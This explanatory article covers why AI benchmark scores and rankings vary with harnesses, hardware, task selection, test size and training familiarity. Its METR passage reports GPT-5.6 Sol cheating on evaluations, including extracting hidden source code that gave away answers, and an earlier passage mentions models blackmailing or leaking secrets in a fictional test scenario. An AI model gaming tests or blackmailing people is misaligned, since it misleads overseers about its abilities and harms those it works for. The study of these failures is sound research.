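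Their results also depended on the benchmark when the output was not restricted to a letter. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters became less harmful on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of dangerous requests, even though the same judge was used for both.

Wang and colleagues tested the link with capability directly, using MMLU, an exam that covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, an exam of difficult science questions. For R-Judge, the link depended on the metric. Across 20 models, those that did better on MMLU also tended to have higher balanced accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.71), but hardly higher specificity (0.16). The correlation with specificity had been 0.85 after the first nine models, but it also largely disappeared as the sample grew.

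A metric can correlate with capability and still be good. A model that monitors other agents has to understand what they are doing, so we would expect more capable models to do better on R-Judge. The correlation is harder to defend when a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model is *willing* to cause harm.

Other results suggest that safety is not simply a by-product of capability. In a fictional scenario that tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models tended to behave worse in Wang's original sample (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety), though the correlation was much weaker in a larger sample (−0.16). Models from different developers also differed in safety at similar levels of capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attacks succeeded 8.5% of the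 time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, although both models score about 85% on GPQA's hardest questions.

These results are compatible because capability affects some safety scores strongly and others hardly at all. A company that reports a safer model should therefore also report how the model's capability changed. Li and colleagues recommend comparing safety between models that are equally useful. This would expose an agent that is safe only because it fails or refuses, but most of the 40 benchmarks don't measure usefulness.

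### When disagreement is reasonable

Wang and colleagues did not expect their four benchmarks to agree, because the benchmarks test different behaviors. On this view, a low correlation between AgentHarm and InjecAgent reflects how the models behave rather than an error in either benchmark. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users does not necessarily teach it to ignore instructions in an email.

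If this reply is right, tests of the same behavior should agree, and there is some evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test that used StrongREJECT's harmful requests and three known jailbreaks. The rank correlation between the two across 19 models was 0.72 after adjustment for capability. This is much higher than AgentHarm's correlation with the blackmail scenario (0.13), although the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97) and language models from the same company graded both tests.

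InjecAgent and AgentDojo should also agree, because both test prompt injection, but neither study has yet shown whether they do. In the study by Li and colleagues, InjecAgent scores barely vary and the AgentDojo scores are doubtful. The study by Wang and colleagues covers only five models on AgentDojo.

The fact that benchmarks measure different risks also doesn't justify a ranking that changes with how unclear answers are treated, or an F1 score that can be matched by always giving the same answer. It also makes it harder to justify advertising a model as "safe" based on one benchmark. If resisting fraud requests and resisting prompt injection are separate qualities, a company can learn almost nothing from a good AgentHarm score about how its agent will handle a malicious email.

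## How the software around a model changes its score on agent benchmarks

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one *harness* and 99.9% with another on the same games. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the prompts, carries out the actions the model chooses, manages what the model can remember and ends the test.

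ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, and it recommends using the Standard score to compare models. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize treats how well a model does with its own provider's features as a separate question.

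| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost with Standard | Cost with Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the harnesses differ by 36 points at the maximum level and 45 points at the high level. Astra scores higher with the adapter and no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning, and it costs less.

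OpenAI announced the 99.9% score when it launched Astra, and many reports compared it with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### From the prompt to the score

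Suppose an agent has to repair a program that crashes. A typical test runs like this:

1. The harness combines general instructions, the task and a list of tools into a prompt.
2. The model replies, perhaps with a request to open a file.
3. The harness interprets the reply and carries out the request on an isolated computer.
4. It adds the result to the history and selects what the model will see next.
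5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model says it has finished or reaches a limit.
6. A test program checks whether the repaired program works.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out its actions and updates the state of the task, and one decides when to stop. The model and the harness together form the agent, and the score belongs to both. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, and the research organization Epoch AI describe many settings that can change it:

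| Part of the setup | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Some harnesses specify only the answer format, while others add a planning procedure and worked examples |
| Tools | Which tools the model has and how the harness describes them |
| Interpretation | A misplaced comma may count as a failed action, or the harness may repair it |
| Memory | What the harness drops or summarizes when the history gets too long |
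| Limits | The number of steps, minutes or attempts, as in tests of attacks |
| Access to the model | The company that hosts it, the programming interface and the randomness of its answers |
| Computer | Processor, memory and internet access |
| Scoring | The test program or judge, and the treatment of cheating |

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on what the harness lets it remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth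 as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later found an effect in the same direction.

### Three scores from one set of attempts

The scoring rule can change a result just as much. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

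| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removes all the data on several long tasks that strongly affect the estimate.

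Sol's rank depends on the rule too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models. METR also believes that the prompts in its harness can influence how often a model cheats.

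### Prompts, hosts and sampling error

On simple tests without tools, changing the prompt may change the score little. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions from the GPQA science exam. Epoch AI found that four software packages for running it used different prompts and default levels of randomness. Epoch then tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with several such settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%.

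For a score of 77%, the middle of this range, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 points either way. All the scores from 74% to 80% lie well within the resulting interval of 71% to 83%. Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences between the settings, and repeated runs with the *same* settings varied by a similar amount. A small effect of the prompt is still possible. Because every setting used the same questions, comparing the answers question by question could reveal a smaller difference than this margin suggests.

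The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran the same models through several hosts and found that some returned errors, empty answers or cut-off answers. One host didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment to compare the hosts. It normally makes sure that no errors remain in its public results, but a less careful tester could mistake a fault at the host for a weak model.

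Harnesses cause larger differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI. The margin of error is about 4 points for a model that solves 70% of the problems, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

### The same test on a bigger computer

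An agent that installs software and runs programs also needs a computer with enough memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's specifications to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

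Raising the resource limit to three times the specification mainly reduced crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether then cut these failures by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. With more memory, agents could also use approaches that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

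Memory limits could change the ranking of models, because tight limits favor models that write the few calculations they need over models that start by installing a full set of statistics tools. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it didn't rigorously test other companies' models and doesn't report a case where the ranking changed. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, providing five times the usual amount raised the score by only 1.54 points.

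The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard has rules against such differences. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), entrants must run every task five times and may not change the limits on time, processor, memory or storage. But the same limit can have different effects. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, while the system behind the leaderboard let tasks exceed the limit briefly.

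Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. This threshold applies only to performance on the 89 tasks in the test. As an estimate of command-line work in general, the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

### Does the model or the harness matter more?

To separate the two effects, researchers run several models in several harnesses. A simple statistical model for the results is

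score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The *interaction* is how much better or worse a model scores in a given harness than we would expect from their separate averages. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks. Kimi-K3 averages 66.0 points over all harnesses, Claude Code averages 65.9 over all models, and the overall average is 65.0. Without an interaction, we would expect Kimi-K3 to score 66.0 + 65.9 − 65.0 = 66.9 in Claude Code. It scores 60.0, so the interaction is about −7 points.

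*How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a statistical method to estimate how much models and harnesses each contribute to the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. It finds that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, seem to disagree. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench:

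| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% |

In Vats and Golev's study, changing the harness moves the pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and changing the model moves it by 4 to 10. (The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly fewer solved tasks in four of the six cases, which would make the largest harness gap 10 points.) With 50 tasks, most of these differences could be noise, and Vats and Golev conclude that the two effects are of similar size. Their pass-rate results therefore agree with the finding in *How good is your harness?* that the harness matters about as much as the model, and look different only because both effects are small.

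Other studies get very different ratios, mainly because they chose different models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, selected three models that were close together on a leaderboard, and tested them twice on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | **65.5%** |
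| GPT-5.4 | **55.0%** | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | **59.0%** | 60.5% |

A different model scores highest with each harness. The variance averages 18.48 between harnesses and 2.37 between models, a ratio of 7.8. The ratio is this large partly because the models were meant to be similar and the minimal harness deliberately lacked features such as retries after an error. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio is universal.

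They also count how often two models swap ranks between two harnesses, and find six reversals in nine comparisons. Six is the maximum possible with three models and three harnesses, but random rankings would give 4.5 on average. Some leads are also small. In the improved harness, Kimi had only one more success than GPT-5.4 in 200 attempts.

By contrast, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models that ranged from small and cheap to the most capable available. They ran each one on 54 benchmarks in a neutral harness, Terminus-2, and in its own company's harness. Their statistical model gives every benchmark its own baseline:

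score = benchmark baseline + model effect + harness effect + error

The model effects span 45 points, and the harness effects span 9. No model ran in another company's harness, so the study can't show how well a GPT model would do in Claude Code.

*Harness-Bench* shows that the effect of the model relative to the harness depends on which models are compared. Across all ten models, the models' averages span 17.9 points and the harnesses' averages span 7.2. Without the two weakest models, the spans are 4.9 and 4.3, which is again about equal. A company choosing between a small model and a leading one should therefore look at the model first. If it is choosing between two leading models, the harness may matter just as much.

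Limits on time and computing also affect how much the harness changes a model's score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that switching an OpenAI model from OpenAI's own harness, Codex, to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the agent could still solve the tasks in Terminus-2, but more slowly.

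### Similar pass rates at different prices

Vats and Golev found a much larger difference in the number of tokens, which largely determines what a user pays. They divided all the tokens an agent used, including those for failed tasks, by the number of tasks it solved:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

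OpenCode needs about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. A gap that large would make pass rates a very incomplete basis for choosing an agent, but the true gap may be smaller. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or 750 per turn. That seems too low, because an agent normally resends its instructions and growing history to the model at every turn. Goose reports only a total, while the figures for the other two harnesses explicitly include repeated text that the provider had stored. Vats and Golev mention this difference in accounting as a possible cause but consider the ratio robust.

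Yao and colleagues also tested Goose and OpenCode, counting all input and output tokens for both. Goose used 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, a ratio of 1.3. The tasks and models were different, but the fall in the ratio from 40 to 1.3 suggests that much of the original gap came from how tokens were counted. Costs in *Harness-Bench* still ranged from 15 to 44 cents per task, depending on the harness.

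The harnesses also failed in different ways. In the study by Vats and Golev, OpenHands-SDK submitted wrong solutions to 6 tasks with one model and 8 with the other. The other two harnesses never submitted a wrong solution, but they more often gave up or ran out of time. A user might prefer an agent that gives up to one that submits faulty code, even if both solve the same number of tasks.

### One harness for every model?

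Zhu and colleagues propose that every comparison of models should use the same harness. It would standardize how to call the model, interpret its actions, store its history and set up the computer, while each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. They compare this to tests of graphics chips, which run on the same platform so that differences in speed come from the chip. The harness would have numbered versions so that it could keep up with new technology, and nobody would compare scores from different versions. They suggest starting with smolagents, an open-source harness that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents, has already adapted for several benchmarks.

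One objection to using a common harness is that no harness is neutral. In *Harness-Bench*, six of the seven harnesses were the best choice for at least one model. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than Gemma-4-31B with OpenCode (65.1 to 59.3) but lower with Goose (25.9 to 52.7). Yao and colleagues trace Qwen's failures partly to problems with the tools, which have little to do with how well it could do the work in another harness. A common harness removes differences between harnesses from the comparison, but not differences in how well each model works with the chosen harness.

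Another objection is that a common harness may not resemble any product people use. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the memory settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, because its models were trained to work with those settings. On this view, the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model performs without part of its memory.

Zhu and colleagues reply that commercial harnesses are tuned for their own company's models, so a competitor's model in Codex would be tested on how well it works with software designed for a different model. This is a good argument against using Codex for every model, but it also applies to the common harness, which will suit some models' training better than others'. ARC Prize gives a more specific reason for its minimal harness. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

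Yao and colleagues measured how much models lose by sharing a harness. They chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using the best single harness for every model, this changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points. A well-chosen common harness is therefore less unfair on average than the extreme cases suggest. However, all seven harnesses were complete ones that people use for real work, so the result doesn't carry over to a minimal harness like ARC Prize's.

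Zhang and colleagues accept two approaches: researchers can fix the harness, or they can vary it systematically, testing at least two models in at least two harnesses and reporting how often the ranking changes. In both cases, they want researchers to publish a "harness card" that lists the tools, limits, memory rules and checks. They concede that disclosure may not stop a company from picking the harness that favors its model.

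### The best model and the best product

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what AI can currently do. It warns that adapting the harness to each model can turn into tuning for the benchmark. ARC Prize has decided to publish labeled results from both of its harnesses, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the difference.

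The grid from Zhang and colleagues shows why comparing models and choosing a model with its harness require different rankings. If we ignore the noise, GPT-5.4 has the highest average over the three harnesses, at 59.0%, ahead of GLM-5.1 at 58.2% and Kimi K2.6 at 57.2%. But a buyer who can choose any combination should take GLM-5.1 with the full harness, which scores 65.5%. If GLM-5.1 were only available with the improved harness, where it scores 56.5%, the buyer should choose GPT-5.4 with the full harness, which scores 63.5%.

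Buyers also care about price and whether the work is complete. Across all the models and tasks in *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode has the highest average score, 66.3 compared with 65.5 for OpenClaw. But OpenClaw fully completes nearly the same share of tasks (27.1% compared with 27.0% for OpenCode) and costs 15 cents per task instead of 24. A company that can't use half-finished work would probably choose OpenClaw.

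## How the choice of tasks in a benchmark suite affects who comes first

A benchmark *suite* combines several tasks, each with its own data, and usually averages the results into one score. Even when every model is run in the same harness, the choice of tasks can decide which model comes first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues argued in 2021 that a method can become known as the best partly because it happens to suit the tasks that its research field has accepted.

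### Fifty-five models on eight tasks

The main example Dehghani and colleagues use is SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. These include BoolQ, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, WiC, in which it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and WSC, in which it identifies the noun a pronoun refers to. They recalculated the average scores of about 55 models, most of them variants of the *transformer* (the network design behind today's language models), for different selections of tasks.

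The 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks produced six different winners. In a comparison of ten designs on all eight tasks, the Switch Transformer comes first, followed by mixture of experts (MoE), Adaptive Softmax, the plain transformer and the Universal Transformer. On WSC alone, the Universal Transformer moves from fifth place to first and MoE drops out of the top five. On BoolQ and one other task, Adaptive Softmax wins and the Switch Transformer comes fourth. Each of these designs except the plain transformer wins on some selection of tasks, so someone who wanted to promote one of them could choose tasks that put it first.

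But the same data show that most models can't win through the choice of tasks. If four-task selections produce only six winners, roughly nine out of ten models never come first in any of them. In the closer comparison, three of the ten designs don't reach the top five in any listed selection, and Dehghani and colleagues conclude that suites are quite good at filtering out designs that do badly on most tasks. The Switch Transformer, the overall winner, comes first three times, second six times and fourth once in ten smaller selections. The listed selections are only a sample of the 255 possible ones, but they suggest that the choice of tasks mostly changes the order within a small group of strong models. Some of these changes may be trivial, because a lead of a hundredth of a point counts as a win.

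An overall winner doesn't have to be the best at anything. The Long Range Arena suite compares transformers designed for long inputs. BigBird has the best average over its five tasks but comes first on none of them. Leaving out one task can change the winner:

| Tasks in the average | Winner |
|---|---|
| All five | BigBird |
| Without text classification | BigBird |
| Without document retrieval | BigBird |
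| Without ListOps (nested calculations) | Sparse Transformer |
| Without path-finding in images | Plain transformer |

Averaging scores across tasks favors all-rounders, so a model that is excellent at retrieval but poor at calculation will look mediocre, even to a user who only needs retrieval. In VTAB, a suite that tests how well 32 image models adapt to 19 new tasks, 12 of the models come first on at least one task.

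Somebody has to choose the tasks in a shared suite too. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. Transformers are good at this because they can process the pieces together. Other reasonable tasks might have encouraged more work on other designs, such as convolutional networks, though this can't be tested. Companies also still pick tasks for their own reports. JetBrains Research (2026) notes that the technical report on Qwen3, a family of Chinese language models, uses four coding benchmarks that all consist of small, self-contained problems, so a developer who wants to change code in a large existing program learns little from them.

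### How large a difference a small test can detect

A ranking can also change because a test contains too few questions. Large suites are expensive to run, so researchers have developed *micro-benchmarks*, small selections of questions meant to stand in for a whole test. Some methods choose as few as ten. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked how far apart two models must be before such a test ranks them correctly. Their measure, the *minimum detectable ability difference* (MDAD), works like this:

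1. Score many models on the full benchmark and on the small selection.
2. Group all pairs of models by how far apart they are on the full benchmark, in steps of half a percentage point.
3. For each group, calculate the share of pairs that the small selection puts in the same order.
4. The MDAD is the smallest difference at which this share reaches 80%.

An example shows why the MDAD can be large. Suppose only model A answers 17% of questions correctly, only model B answers another 13% correctly, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. A's accuracy is then 4 points higher. In a random sample of 100 questions, A's expected lead is 4 questions, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so A comes out ahead only about 74% of the time. Yauney and colleagues measured something close to this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with about 12,000 questions, where the MDAD was 4.4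 points for 100 questions drawn at random.

Choosing questions carefully instead of at random helps when the test is very small. With ten questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the best selection method had an MDAD of 6 points, while most others had MDADs of nearly 15. With about 250 questions or more, random selection did about as well as the other methods, and all the MDADs were 2 points or less.

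Whether that is good enough depends on how similar the models are. In one experiment, Yauney and colleagues chose 100 questions from individual subjects in MMLU-Pro and checked the resulting ranking against new questions from the same subjects. The MDAD was at most 5 points for every method. Among models with 68 to 72 billion parameters, 35.7% of comparisons involved a smaller difference than that, so the researchers count them as not preserved. The share was 33.3% among models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and 6.9% for comparisons between small and large models.

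When two models differ by less than the MDAD, a small test still ranks them correctly more than half the time, but less than 80% of the time. The order is therefore reversed in only some of the 35.7% of cases counted as "not preserved". If the test ranks 50% to 80% of these pairs correctly, its mistakes on them amount to about 7% to 18% of all comparisons between the large models.

Small tests identify the best models more reliably than they rank those in the middle. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, the best model differed from two thirds of the others by more than the MDAD of a 25-question test, while a model in the middle differed by that much from only one third. A company can therefore use a small test to draw up a shortlist, but it needs a larger one to choose from that list.

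### Five tasks or twenty-two

Adding questions makes the result on each task more precise, but it doesn't show what would happen with different tasks. *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) measured the effect of changing the tasks for programs that interpret brain signals. The signals come from shining near-infrared light through the scalp to measure oxygen in the blood. A program then tries to work out, for example, whether the person is tapping with the left or the right hand.

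Mäkelä and Ruotsalo tested ten such programs on people whose data had not been used in training. They ranked the programs on 22 independent tasks, then repeated the ranking with random sets of five tasks:

| | 5 tasks | 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the full ranking (median) | 0.92 | 1 by definition |
| Range for 95% of the sets | 0.67 to 0.99 | – |
| Pairs that differ significantly, out of 45 | 2 (median) | 15 |

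Although the median correlation is 0.92, an unlucky set of five tasks can rank the programs very differently. A correlation of 0.67 is about what we would get if the best of the ten programs fell to eighth place and the others kept their order. The correlations are also slightly inflated because the five tasks are among the 22. Agreement with a ranking based on 22 different tasks would probably be lower.

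The number of significant differences is the more serious problem. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo used the Nemenyi test, which compares the average ranks of two methods over all tasks. For ten methods and N tasks, the averages must differ by more than

3.164 × √(10 × 11 / (6 × N))

at the usual 5% level. With five tasks, that is 6.1 places, when the largest possible difference is 9. With 22 tasks, it is still 2.9 places. Showing that two methods with average ranks one place apart really differ would take about 184 tasks. The test is strict because it allows for all 45 comparisons, so someone who planned to compare only two methods could manage with fewer.

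A compact neural network called fNIRSNet23 has the highest average accuracy on the benchmark, 57.8%, but three other programs do not differ from it significantly. One of these is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple statistical method that averages 56.8%. When the programs are trained and tested on data from the same person, LDA comes first. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo contrast these results with a review of 32 earlier deep learning studies, 26 of which reported that deep learning beat traditional methods. Most studies in the field use a single small dataset, so some of those earlier results may have depended on the choice of data, although differences in processing and tuning could also explain them.

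The choice of tasks affects rankings more when the tasks are less similar. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tests how well seven models add logging statements to code in six programming languages. The rankings for these languages have an average correlation of 0.912 with one another, and the same two models come first and second in every language. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: Testing the Predictive Validity of Commonsense Benchmarks* (2026) examines a much larger change of task, from tests of common sense to the practical tasks they are supposed to predict. Models typically move by six or seven places between the two rankings, and the top three models in each have little overlap.

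### Choosing a few tasks to stand for many

Choosing the five tasks carefully, rather than at random, may make a misleading ranking less likely. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, compare several ways to choose tasks without first running any models. They describe each dataset by features such as its size, then look for a varied selection. One simple method starts with the dataset furthest from the average and keeps adding whichever dataset is least similar to those already chosen.

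On a suite of 112 datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats, the best strategy for selecting datasets needed only five to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. Several strategies also beat random selection on 57 language tasks. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, the improvement was small and mostly not significant. A correlation of 0.95 is not enough to show that a selection method works, because random sets of five tasks already had a median correlation of 0.92 in the brain-signal benchmark. The comparison with random selection therefore matters more than the correlation.

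*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses the results of earlier models instead. It runs a new model on a few benchmarks and predicts the remaining scores from the correlations between benchmarks. With one known benchmark A and one unknown benchmark B, the prediction is

predicted B = mean of B + r × (s_B / s_A) × (score on A − mean of A)

where r is the correlation between the benchmarks among earlier models, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of their scores. Suppose earlier models averaged 60 on A and 50 on B, both standard deviations are 10, and r is 0.9. A new model that scores 80 on A gets a predicted score of 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68 on B.

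The prediction assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones. If its developers trained it specifically for A, it may score 55 on B, and its score on A would not reveal this. Two new models that both score 80 on A get the same predicted score on B, however different they are. A small selection can therefore rank a new model wrongly even if it reproduces the ranking of every known model perfectly.

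Studies often hide this problem by splitting one collection of models at random, so the "new" models are of the same kind as the old ones. Yauney and colleagues cite a harder test by Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, who used weaker models to help choose questions and then predicted the scores of stronger ones. Anyone checking whether a new model is the best yet is in the same situation. In this test, random selection and one related method had smaller errors than the more elaborate methods.

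Mäkelä and Ruotsalo also publish two reduced versions of their brain-signal benchmark, which leave out tasks that were less useful for telling the ten programs apart. They say that this usefulness depends on which programs they tested. Both versions drop a memory task on which nine programs score between 34% and 37%, when guessing would give 33%. The tenth, MultiRocket+Hydra, scores 47.5%. The dataset has only ten participants, so this lead may not hold up, but the reduced versions can't show it at all. Both also omit a finger-tapping task on which none of the ten programs did much better than chance. If a future program solves it, users of the reduced versions won't notice.

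### Models that have practiced for the test

Rankings may change from test to test because models have different strengths or because the tests are noisy. They may also change because some models have trained more on the kinds of questions a particular test uses. Suppose one model has seen many short word problems in training and another has seen many multiple-choice questions. The first may score higher on GSM8K and the second on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, even if one of them is better at mathematics.

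Developers can create such differences. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects training documents by their similarity to the questions in a benchmark. Data selected for one benchmark gives the best or joint-best results on it, but can lower scores on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) trained coding models on individual tasks, such as repairing or completing code. In all six settings, the model improved on the task it was trained on, but the gains did not carry over consistently to other coding tasks.

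In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether benchmarks rank models differently because the models have had unequal practice. They gave 61 models the same additional training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings moved closer together. The finding fits earlier work from Hardt's group on MMLU and GSM8K. There, newer models scored much higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing, but the difference disappeared after all the models had received the same training for the test.

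The extra training requires suitable data for every benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces it with reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data, and reports a similar effect. The rankings on GSM8K and MathQA differed considerably before the reinforcement learning and were much closer afterwards.

This is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes part of the disagreement between language model benchmarks, but it can't fully explain the disagreement in every suite. In the brain-signal benchmark, every program was trained from scratch on the same data for each task, so all were equally prepared. The ranking still depended on which five tasks were chosen, probably partly because of noise and partly because of real differences between the programs.

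Practice can also inflate scores without changing the ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two models on 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark and on versions of them with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. The altered tasks may be harder, so the drops don't measure exactly how much familiarity had raised the scores. If both models had practiced about equally, their order would still be informative even though their scores were too high.

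Equal training also changes what the ranking measures, from a model's performance as released to what Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call its *potential*. Potential is how well the model performs after further training, which matters to a hospital that plans to train a model on its own records. Someone who uses a chatbot as released needs a ranking of released models on tasks like their own.

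## Combining many benchmarks into one ranking or index

A buyer who has to pick one model based on several benchmarks needs a way to combine the results. The method can use only the order of the models on each metric, as an election with ranked ballots does, or it can use the scores themselves. Both approaches have problems that more data won't remove.

### Metrics as voters

Suppose three metrics rank three models like this:

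| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If each metric has one vote, A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C and C beats A. Every model loses to another, so majority voting doesn't produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for human voters in 1785.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same pattern in HELM's results for the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. These are the figures for formal logic, where less time and shorter output are better:

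| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

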